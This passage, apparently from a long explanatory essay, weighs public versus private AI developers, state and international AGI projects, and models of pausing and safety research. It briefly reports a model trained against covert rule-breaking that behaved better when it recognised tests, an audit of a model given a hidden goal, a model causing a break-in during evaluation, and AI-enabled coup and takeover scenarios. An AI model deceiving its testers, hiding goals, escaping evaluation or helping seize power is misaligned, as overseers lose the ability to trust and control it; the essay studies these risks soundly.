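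That was reasonable for a model with less knowledge than its commercial competitors, but it would be reckless for a frontier model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A public developer at the frontier would therefore have to give up some of the openness that makes Apertus easy to trust.

### The 2026 version and its users

Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026, and the project's website still listed it as the current version in late November. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, report that they trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller one on another 4 trillion. The new models can interpret images and sound and work through a problem before answering. Working through problems first raised the smaller model's maths scores by up to 20 percentage points. The smaller model also followed instructions better than any other model in the comparison,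 including commercial ones. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models in general still trail those whose developers release the parameters but not the training data.

Apertus has found users who care about more than raw ability. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents instead of sending them to a company, and a Basel newsroom uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts, according to CSCS (2026). Swissinfo's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr* reports more than four million downloads but only about 70 outside deployments known to the project. Some early users called the first version unusable. The next major version is due in 2027.

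Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Apertus may even help those companies slightly, because they can copy the Swiss team's changes to the model's design and training, which made training 30 to 40 per cent more efficient in small-scale experiments.

### Public money without public builders

Other governments have paid for models. The European Union is helping to fund OpenEuroLLM, a project that began in 2025 with a budget of about €37 million and 20 participating organisations. Singapore's SEA-LION project has adapted Apertus and other models for Southeast Asian languages.

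South Korea's government chose a more competitive approach. In August 2025 it picked five teams, all led by companies, to build national AI models with public support, aiming for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. It planned to eliminate teams about every six months, and dropped two in January 2026. Although the teams have public funding, they are under as much pressure to hurry as a company with impatient investors, because a slow team loses its support.

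Apertus and the South Korean teams show that public funding is a poor guide to how fast a developer works. The Swiss universities behind Apertus can take their time because their funding doesn't depend on beating anyone. But they still need to show that people use the model, or politicians may question the need for the supercomputer.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the government to give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts, and to give their supplies priority for national defence. Companies would still have done much of the work and kept the profits. The proposal would have used public money to speed up AI, which is almost the opposite of what supporters of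 a slower public developer want.

Congress hasn't created such a programme. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to set up in November 2025. His order compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but the mission aims to speed up science. It combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with government data so that researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to run experiments. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to work with it. This makes the government a customer and partner of the frontier developers, which gives them another reason to improve their models.

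A true state project to train frontier models would be much more drastic. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains one way a US president might create one. The Defense Production Act lets the government control the supply of essential materials and make companies accept defence contracts. If the government directed most of the advanced chips to its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the companies would remain in private hands. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this, especially without the approval of Congress or a court.

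Such a project would have two advantages for safety. There would be fewer domestic competitors, and economic models of the race suggest that replacing racing developers does far more good than adding a cautious one. The government could also better protect the model from theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may need government help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing a model. An extra year of safety work does little good if a less careful country steals the model in the first month.

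### Could a state project stop itself?

Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say whether a state project would be a good idea. She interviewed experts about how to make one safer if it happened, and proposes seven features:

1. Technical staff report dangerous capabilities to the leadership at regular intervals, after every large increase in computing and whenever a model shows an ability on a warning list.
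2. Work stops when the danger passes a set level. Staff as well as leaders can call an emergency pause, and nobody starts the next stage without evidence that it is safe.
3. A board of technical experts can approve or forbid the training of new models, with legal powers from Congress.
4. Internal auditors check how the project handles risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
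5. A geopolitics division follows rival countries and prepares for crises, such as a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
6. Engineers develop ways to verify that countries are obeying any future limits on AI, perhaps using features built into the chips.
7. The board limits how much authority AI systems have when they help to build their successors.

The details matter, especially those of the reporting rule. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework required new tests each time effective computing doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. Effective computing counts better methods as well as more chips. A 64-fold increase would trigger six rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

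Urgent warnings would need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send critical messages to the president. In its first year, the system cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants staff to have a formal way to dispute decisions, with a representative who can argue their case so that they stay anonymous.

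Most of these features help the leaders detect danger. Only the pause rules and the board would make them act on it, and both depend on people being willing to stop a project whose purpose is to win. Hastings-Woodhouse says the leaders should be ready to give up the goal of building AGI quickly if it can't be done safely.

By late 1944 it was clear that Germany wasn't close to having a bomb, but almost everyone on the original Manhattan Project carried on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who resigned, was a rare exception. A large project creates careers, rivalries and military plans that can outlast its original purpose, so an AI project would need its right to stop written into law from the beginning.

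Outside supervision would also be difficult, as it is with public utilities and the US Navy. A board that gets its powers from Congress would be better than an internal safety team, because the president couldn't simply ignore it. But the president might choose its members, and Congress might want to win the AI race too.

### An international laboratory

CERN, the model for many proposals, began in 1954 with 12 European countries. Its members contribute roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. Its founding treaty forbids work for military purposes and requires it to make its results public.

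These rules suit particle physics because nobody can sell a Higgs boson or use one as a weapon. Member countries of an AI laboratory would want its discoveries for their companies and armed forces, and publishing everything would be dangerous if the laboratory's models were dangerous. Money would be a problem as well. CERN's annual budget is about $1.5 billion, about 2 per cent of the $80 billion a year that Anthropic's computing commitments would average over ten years.

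The name "CERN for AI" also covers plans very different from the slow, heavily tested project that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. In February 2025 the European Commission used it for a €20 billion fund to build giant computing centres. Companies as well as scientists could use these centres to train larger models, which would add to the race.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a more radical version, in which the United States and China merge two of their best developers, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments put their AI investments into the joint lab. Each country would get a version of the same model, adapted to its own politics and values. They would also split the computing power for running it about equally, because a country running 10,000 times fewer copies than the other would be far weaker even with the same model.

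Goldstein and Salib argue that disarmament is much less attractive for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a country that gives up some missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, while one that gives up AI also loses new medicines and economic growth. But AI models are software, so countries can share them at almost no cost. If each side always had the other's best model, neither could use AI to dominate the other. However, a country could share an old model and keep a better one secret. To address this, they propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world, so that a secret project would be worse than what both countries already have.

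They expect the laboratory to take more care than two racing countries would, which is plausible. But it can go only as slowly as its lead over secret projects allows. If the laboratory were six months ahead of anything either country could build in secret, a secret project could overtake it during a year of safety tests, and both governments would have a reason to start one. Pooling money and talent might extend the lead to two years, which would give the laboratory time for the tests. For a longer delay, each country would need some way to check that the other had no secret project. If they had that, they could agree to slow down without merging their work.

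Goldstein and Salib say that the only downside of such a peace is "giving up a shot at ruling the world". That may be true for the United States and China, but everyone else would depend on a technology that those two governments controlled together. People in India or Brazil might not find that much more reassuring than a race.

### Who controls the people in control?

The case for public control is strongest when citizens can see what a developer does and remove the people responsible. Apertus meets the first condition very well, because anyone can inspect its data and read the charter that sets out the values it should follow. It meets the second less well, because Swiss voters don't elect the researchers, and the universities' distance from the government protects the model from politicians partly by making its developers less answerable to voters.

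A government that controls a model more closely can also control the model's output. China already requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models free of what he called ideological bias, including ideas about diversity and inclusion. These rules apply to models that companies built. Both governments could go further with their own models, and if a project were secret, nobody outside it would know.

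Secrecy can weaken democratic control even inside a government. Voters can't punish a government for taking risks that they and most of their representatives haven't heard about. Congress paid for most of the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was for. Vice-president Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before he had to decide whether to use the bomb.

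The most serious objection to a state project is what could happen if it succeeds. *Against racing to AGI* considers the possibility of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that whoever has it could take control of the world. Making the AI do exactly what its owner wants would not prevent this if the owner wants that control. The paper also warns of preventive war. A country that expects to be at a rival's mercy may attack first, particularly if the rival can't convincingly promise to leave it alone. A government's project would probably look more threatening than a company's, because nobody would doubt that the armed forces could use it.

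A government AI project could also be dangerous at home. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and some have fallen because those people refused. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems could replace many of these people and follow orders. A company's leaders could also try to seize power this way, but the government would have its army and other companies' AI to stop them. If one government project had the only powerful AI in the country, nobody would be able to stop its leaders.

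An invented example shows how this could outweigh a gain in safety. Suppose racing companies have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by accident. If they avoid that, there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody uses their AI to seize power permanently. The combined risk is 21.6 per cent. A single state project that cut the accident risk to 10 per cent would still be the worse choice if its leaders, having avoided an accident, had more than about a 13 per cent chance of seizing power permanently.

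A slow project could last for several elections, so trusting the current government may not be a good enough reason to think 13 per cent is far too high. A ten-year American project would run under at least two presidents, and the one who started it couldn't choose who finished it. A slower project would allow more time for safety research, but it would also create more chances for the wrong person to end up in charge.

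This objection is much weaker against a public option. A Swiss model that anyone can download gives no government official special power. An international laboratory falls in between, because its members can watch one another but could also agree to share power at everyone else's expense.

### Widely held shares instead of public control

In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an alternative called open global investment. Private companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. A German teacher's pension fund or the government of Kenya could then own part of the company that built superintelligence and receive part of its profits.

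Bostrom thinks this could happen more easily than nationalisation or a treaty, because it uses existing institutions and company leaders have less reason to fight it. He also thinks it would divide power better than a Manhattan Project. A government running its own project can take a dangerous step without anyone else's agreement, whereas a company and the government regulating it would both have to approve. That protection would work only if at least one of them wanted to be careful, and they would both approve if the company wanted profit and the government wanted to beat China.

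Critics object that the plan would most reward founders and early investors, who already own much of these companies and who, some critics believe, have put everyone in danger. Bostrom replies that societies don't usually confiscate investments made under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax enormous gains at a higher rate. Another worry is that managers could divert a company's wealth to themselves. He replies that officials and charity managers misuse their positions too, so this counts against companies only if the problem is worse there.

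Many people also couldn't afford AI shares even if they were allowed to buy them. The poorest half of the world's adults own about 2 per cent of its wealth. If they owned the same proportion of AI shares, they would receive about $2 of every $100 in dividends. Governments could buy shares for their citizens, but the countries with the most poor people have the least money to do so.

Open global investment wouldn't slow AI development and might accelerate it. When a company sells new shares, it can spend the money on more computing power. It receives nothing directly when investors buy existing shares from each other, but strong demand raises the share price and makes it easier to raise money later.

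Anthropic's listing in November 2026 partly tested the idea by letting members of the public buy a stake in a frontier developer. However, its founders kept a majority of the votes, so the new shareholders will share in any profits but can't make the company slow down if they start to think AI won't go well.

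## Does extra time make AI safer?

A developer that delays training its next model by a year gives people another year to make that model less dangerous. Researchers can learn more about controlling AI before a more capable system exists. Testers can examine the current model for longer, and legislatures can pass laws and staff the agencies that enforce them. People can also discover small failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, while the systems behind them are still weak enough to stop.

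The year could also achieve very little. The developer might spend it on improving its products rather than on safety. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team and dissolved the team within a year. Safety researchers might not make much progress until they can study the later model. If the supply of chips keeps growing during a pause, AI capabilities may jump suddenly when it ends.

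More testing helps most with the worst systems. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that a system's chance of failing each safety test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80 per cent risk would pass three tests less than 1 per cent of the time. One with a 20 per cent risk would pass all three about half the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk 73 per cent of the time. Three tests would catch almost every very dangerous system but leave the developer unsure whether the risk was 10 or 20 per cent. They would be useless if the developer had already decided to go ahead whatever the results.

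Institutions can waste time too. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber attacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the incidents it covers still have no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The institute sees a similar weakness in a proposal for mandatory government tests of frontier models. The testing agency couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. A longer gap between models would help the agency finish its tests, but so would more staff.

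### The danger of waiting and the danger of advancing

Whether slowing down helps depends partly on where the danger comes from. State hazard is the danger that a model of a given capability poses for each month it exists. The longer people run the model, the more chances there are for them to lose control of it. Step hazard is the danger of each advance in capability, because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. Step hazard depends on how far the developer advances, not on how long that takes.

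In an invented example, staying with the current model adds 0.5 percentage points of risk a month (a state hazard), and moving to the next model adds 10 points once (a step hazard).

| | Months until the next model | Total state hazard | Step hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 12 | 6 points | 10 points | 15% |
| Half speed, no extra safety research | 24 | 12 points | 10 points | 20% |
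| Half speed, with research that halves both hazards | 24 | 6 points | 5 points | 10% |

For a total hazard H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), which is slightly lower than H because a catastrophe can happen only once. At half speed, the old model exists for an extra year and the step to the new one is as dangerous as before, so slowing down without doing more safety work raises the risk. The delay is worthwhile here only if safety research removes more than 27 per cent of the total hazard.

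### A cap on danger and a limit on delay

Safety productivity is how much a given amount of safety research changes the chance of catastrophe. Gan (2026) builds a model around it in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers the same period of rapid progress as his model of the race, but Gan leaves out the competition and asks what a regulator could promise if developers obeyed the rules.

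1. Computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, half of it goes to capability research, 45 per cent to serving customers and 5 per cent to safety research.
2. Better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the second half of the progress comes in the last three.
3. Safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later model. A month of research at the usual 5 per cent share removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Using all the computing power for safety, 20 times the usual share, makes knowledge grow only 2.74 times as fast.
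4. The danger in any month is the state hazard, plus the step hazard multiplied by the speed of progress, all reduced by the safety knowledge gained so far.

The regulator promises to cap the danger in any month, an idea Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. He sets the cap at a hazard of 4.9 percentage points a month, or about 1.6 points for each of three companies. The regulator also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a rival can't take the lead.

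The final model makes these promises hard to keep together. Without any safety knowledge, its state hazard would lead to a catastrophe within about 11 days on average. That hazard is 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. Even with all the computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes 17.2. The regulator has 30 months, which is the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay. No plan can keep both promises if the productivity of safety research is below 57 per cent of the figure Gan assumes. At half his figure, for example, the task takes at least 34 months.

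A regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research is therefore can't guarantee both the cap on danger and the timetable. Suppose it enforces the cap, and developers slow down just enough to stay under it. They fall 12 months behind the full-speed schedule if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 25 months behind if it is half as productive and 52 months behind if it is a quarter as productive. If the regulator instead fixed the share of computing power that goes to each activity, development would keep to a known timetable, but nobody would know how dangerous it was.

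### Learning first

One of Gan's plans fulfils both promises under a fairly wide range of assumptions. For 12 months, the developer trains no stronger model and uses all its computing power for safety research. It then makes the same progress it would have made at full speed, but a year later. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the same capability research needs only 12.5 per cent of it instead of 50 per cent, and the other 87.5 per cent goes to safety.

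This plan works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, a threshold Gan calls the plan's productivity bound. At that threshold, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in his main full-speed scenario. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the chance is 2 per cent.

Customers receive nothing for 30 months. Over five years, they lose 13 per cent of the value of the AI services they would have had at full speed. The loss is limited because computing power keeps growing, which makes the later years far more valuable than the early ones.

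A commercial developer probably couldn't follow this plan, because it would have no sales for two and a half years while its computing power grew 32-fold. Gan simply assumes that this growth continues. A public developer wouldn't need customers, but taxpayers would have to pay for all the new chips. Because a commercial developer depends on sales and can't stop selling, the choice of owner could matter here even if public and private managers were equally cautious.

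Customers would lose much less under the plan if there were better evidence of how productive safety research is. If the regulator could be sure that it was at least as productive as Gan assumes, the learning period could last 7.5 months. The developer would then use 21 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 40 per cent for safety research and 39 per cent for customers. Customers would lose 4.1 per cent of five years' value, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 8 per cent.

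If the danger stayed at the monthly cap for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's plan is much safer than that because its danger stays well below the cap until near the end. A limit on the total danger over the whole period would protect people more directly than a monthly cap.

### Nobody has measured safety productivity

Gan's inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. Besides the 18 months and the 75 per cent, he uses the group's estimate that a government cap on each company's risk could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40 per cent while keeping the country ahead of its closest rival. He treats the cap as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be for both percentages to be right, which gives the 8.3 per cent a month. If the group had estimated 60 per cent instead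 of 40, the same calculation would give 3.6 per cent.

An older guess, in McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), is far more pessimistic. McAleese supposed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. At Gan's rate, a year of research would lower it from 50 to about 22 per cent, ignoring any danger during that year. On Gan's scale, his figure is about 35 times McAleese's.

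Part of that difference may reflect real progress. McAleese, writing before ChatGPT, expected safety research to become more relevant as researchers became able to work on systems closer to the dangerous ones. Amodei now argues that recent models have made this research far more productive. But neither measured how much a month of research lowers the chance of losing control of AI.

Researchers have measured progress on narrower problems. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. That is about five halvings, and the final model in Gan's scenario needs almost six. However, the trained model was also more likely to recognise that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may be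 good behaviour only during tests, which would not make the model safer in use.

AI can also do some safety research. In 2025 Anthropic built an AI agent that searches other models for hidden goals, and tested it on a model that researchers had deliberately given a hidden goal. The agent found the goal in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Three out of four teams of human researchers had succeeded in an earlier, similar exercise. Automation could make each month of a pause much more useful, since a developer can run thousands of agents at once. But agents that can do safety research can probably help with capability research too, so the benefit depends on which work the developer gives them.

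This also makes a rule about safety research hard to enforce. An inspector can count chips but may struggle to classify an experiment that makes a model both more obedient and more capable. A company required to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety research could meet part of the target by relabelling work it would have done anyway.

### When slowing down backfires

Gan also considers what would happen if safety research achieved nothing. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. In Gan's version, this leaves 7.7 per cent for capability research and stretches development from 18 to 30 months. The chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points because dangerous models exist for longer. Another proposal, which requires developers to use older models for AI research, raises the risk by 16.8 points because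 most of the extra time comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

He then tests the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, including whether it gets easier as models improve and whether earlier findings still help keep new models safe.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe across the ten sets |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
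| 12-month pause in capability research, with the freed computing power used for safety | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
| Cap on monthly danger | Anything from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall |
| Older models for AI research | Anything from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall |

Only rules that move computing power into safety research early reliably help. A developer that is slow for some other reason, such as a small budget or bureaucracy, doesn't get this benefit. If it has a powerful model and too few safety researchers, its slowness could make a catastrophe more likely.

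A pause can also leave developers with unused computing power. Bostrom lists this as one way a pause could backfire, because chips and algorithms would keep improving while nobody trained a stronger model, and progress could be explosive once the pause ended. The world would also have had less practice at living with weaker AI. In an extreme case, a pause might last until people could build a dangerous system on home computers, and no government could control that.

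In Gan's model, developers do catch up after a pause. A 12-month pause at the beginning delays the final model by only 5.2 months if the developer then uses its extra chips to go faster. Yet the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it, because the developer waits while its model is still fairly harmless and then spends less time with the dangerous ones. A pause that begins after about month 13 has the opposite effect, because the developer is then waiting with a dangerous model.

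That result assumes that an advance is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. If sudden jumps are more dangerous because testers and institutions can't keep up, catching up after a pause could do more harm than the pause does good. Gan's learn-first plan avoids the jump by returning to the old pace and using the spare chips for safety. A developer in a race would be tempted to use every chip to catch up, so the regulator would have to control the restart as well as the pause.

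### An early pause or a late one?

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once the real system exists. Before then, researchers have to study weaker models and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards they can probe the system under controlled conditions, correct the faults they find and use its abilities to help with the work. He divides the time after AGI becomes available into four phases:

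| Phase | Length | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers first get access to the system | Weeks to months | Very rapid |
| They have solved the easiest problems | About a year | Still fast |
| The advantage of having the system wears off | Several years | About as fast as before AGI |
| Only fundamental problems remain | Indefinite | Very slow |

If this is right, waiting a few months just before deployment could be worth more than waiting several years earlier on. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing, in many cases for no more than a few years. He also warns that people who decide an early pause was pointless may refuse a later one that would be useful.

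The four phases are also assumptions. They are plausible, since engineers usually learn more from a real machine than from a prototype, but they depend on researchers being able to study the system safely. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can do damage while its developer is still evaluating it. A system capable enough to speed up safety research may also be able to escape from the researchers.

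Gan compares early and late pauses. In each case, the developer stops capability research for 12 months and uses that research's computing power for safety instead. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

| Safety research by the end of development | Early knowledge that still applies to the final model | Best time to start the pause | Fall in risk if it starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts at the best time |
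|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | At once | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as productive | All | At once | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| As productive as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as productive | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

An early pause does as well as a late one, or nearly as well, in every row. It protects people from the dangers of the intervening months, and research during a late pause has to be much more productive to make up for that lost protection. Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if later research is more productive and much of the early knowledge goes out of date, and even then it gains only about 3 points. Bostrom's burst of progress could be larger than the threefold increase Gan tests, so the comparison doesn't rule out a strong case for waiting.

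A late pause also needs precise timing. With the assumptions in the last row and a monthly cap about three times as high as the one in Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause keeps the danger under the cap only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, researchers can't learn enough during the year to protect the final model, and if it starts later, the danger has already exceeded the cap. A government would have about ten weeks to act, so it would need the law, inspectors and criteria for stopping in place beforehand.

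If Bostrom is right, a public developer that took twice as long over everything would spend most of the extra years on systems from which researchers learn relatively little. It would do better to delay only in the months after AGI became available, but it would then have to pause just when its model had become most valuable.

### Learning about everyday harms

With everyday harms, people can learn from mistakes, so the main question is how widely to use AI while they do. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. The technology makes each sector more productive, but it may turn out to have harmful uses, such as disinformation that damages democracy. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to stop pupils using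 chatbots after discovering that pupils learn less with them.

In the model, every year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely. Suppose people initially think there is an even chance that AI will prove seriously harmful, and that if it is, the harm will appear after five years on average. If no harm appears, the chance that AI is seriously harmful falls to 27 per cent after five years and 12 per cent after ten. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that the sectors where AI could do least damage should adopt it first and the others should wait. Private companies adopt it too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Taxes tailored to each sector could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, the government can still help by banning AI from the most sensitive sectors until the risk is low enough.

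They also find that when the potential damage is large, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage if people misuse it, and delay loses a smaller share of the total benefits when most of them lie far in the future. If people discount future benefits at 5 per cent a year and AI's benefits grow at 2 per cent, waiting a year loses about 3 per cent of their total value. If the benefits grow at 4 per cent, it loses about 1 per cent.

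The case for waiting is weaker if people learn about harms mainly by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that harm comes to light at the same rate no matter how many sectors have adopted AI. Joshua Gans (2024) questions this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If regulators learn from real use, faster adoption reveals problems sooner, which is especially useful when people can reverse it. A bank could try an AI system for sorting complaints and switch it off if customers suffered. Nobody could run that kind of trial on a superintelligence that might escape human control.

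### A speed limit

Some side effects appear only when millions of people use a system, and others only after several years. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both ways of learning in its model of a company that can expand a technology but can't reverse the expansion. The company may know more than the regulator, and it has more to gain from success or less to lose from harm than society does.

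One recommendation is an adaptive speed limit, where a regulator caps how far a company can expand in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. For example, the regulator might let a company offer an AI tutor to 100,000 pupils in the first year and 200,000 in the second. It could then allow a million in the third year if the pupils did well, or hold the number at 200,000 if they did badly.

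The company may go more slowly than the limit. It might have learned something worrying, or it might want to stay small in case bad news arrives after the expansion can no longer be reversed. Because the company is more eager to expand than society is, society would want it to hold back in either case. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the company knows or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better result in the worst case. They also show that the regulator would have no reason to abandon the limit later, which makes it easier for companies to believe that the limit will last. The same kind of limit works when the purpose of going slowly is to allow time for safety research or new laws.

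This result weakens the case for public ownership, because a government that can set and enforce a good speed limit doesn't need to own the developer to slow it down. The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that society then does at least as well as under direct government control, and sometimes better, because the company can act on information the government lacks.

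But the proof assumes that the regulator can see how far the technology has advanced. That is realistic for the number of pupils using an AI tutor, but much less so for a model that a company uses only internally to design the next one. A public owner might find it easier to observe that internal use.

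## What would be lost by waiting?

Slowing AI down also delays its benefits, and how much people lose depends on what they have to wait for. If a government withheld existing models, a hospital could lose a tool it uses today. If developers trained new models more slowly, the hospital would keep its tool but get a better one later. If they postponed superintelligence, everyone would wait longer for discoveries that only a superintelligence could make.

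Most proposals for pacing or a pause concern new models and would leave existing ones in use, though there are exceptions, such as Gan's learn-first plan, which takes computing power away from customers. People would probably get more out of existing models during the wait, because many have barely started using them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49 per cent of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024, when the question was slightly different. Only 24 per cent used them every day.

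A change of owner could interrupt existing services even if research continued at the same speed. That might happen if a government took over a company and the engineers who ran its products left. Adding a public option alongside the companies would not take any services away from their customers.

### What AI has delivered so far

Some of the best medical evidence comes from breast-cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44 per cent fewer scans to read.

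Finding more cancers doesn't always save lives, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that chance could explain. The trial is good evidence that AI can save radiologists' time without missing more cancers, but it doesn't show that fewer women die.

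AI can also help design drugs. The company Insilico Medicine used it to choose a biological target for a fatal lung disease and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on that target. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres among patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 among those taking a placebo. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial is needed to show whether the drug works.

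AI's clearest success in basic science is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

AlphaFold and the Swedish screening system are specialised and need far less computing power than frontier language models, so most proposals for pacing wouldn't cover them. Researchers could keep improving AI of this kind while frontier development slowed down, although better general-purpose models might have helped them.

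AI can produce many results of which few are useful. In 2023 DeepMind announced that another of its systems had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

Studies of office work also give mixed results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that gave an AI assistant to different groups at different times. With the assistant, workers resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most. In experiments with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by about 26 per cent.

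METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found the opposite in early 2025. It asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may no longer exist. But the programmers' mistake is a reason to be careful with surveys like Gottfried and colleagues', in which 30 per cent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 per cent said they hurt it.

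Even when AI saves workers time, the effect on the economy may not show up for a while. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time on average, but two years after the release of ChatGPT, neither their earnings nor their hours had measurably changed.

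Careful studies take a year or more to run and publish, so they probably understate what current models can do. They also suggest that organisations take years to get the full benefit of a model. If so, they might lose little at first by getting the next model a year late, because they would still be learning to use the last one.

### Decades of medical progress in a few years

The larger promises concern AI that doesn't exist yet. Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace.

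On these figures, a two-year delay would leave medicine 18 years of ordinary research behind where it would otherwise have been, because AI would have made 20 years of progress in that time and human researchers alone would make 2. But once AI arrived, it would make up those 18 years of research in 1.8 years, so each treatment would reach patients at most about 1.8 years late.

One objection to Amodei's prediction is that trials and approval delay new medicines more than a lack of ideas does. A new drug takes roughly 12 years to go from discovery to market, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Quantifying High Cost Of Caution May Speed Drug Approval Process*, and much of that time goes on trials and approval. Moderna finished designing its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public, but US regulators didn't authorise it until December.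 Even a superintelligence could have saved only a few days on the design. The other 11 months went on testing, manufacturing and approval. The Becker Friedman Institute reports an estimate that a half-year delay in approving pandemic vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars.

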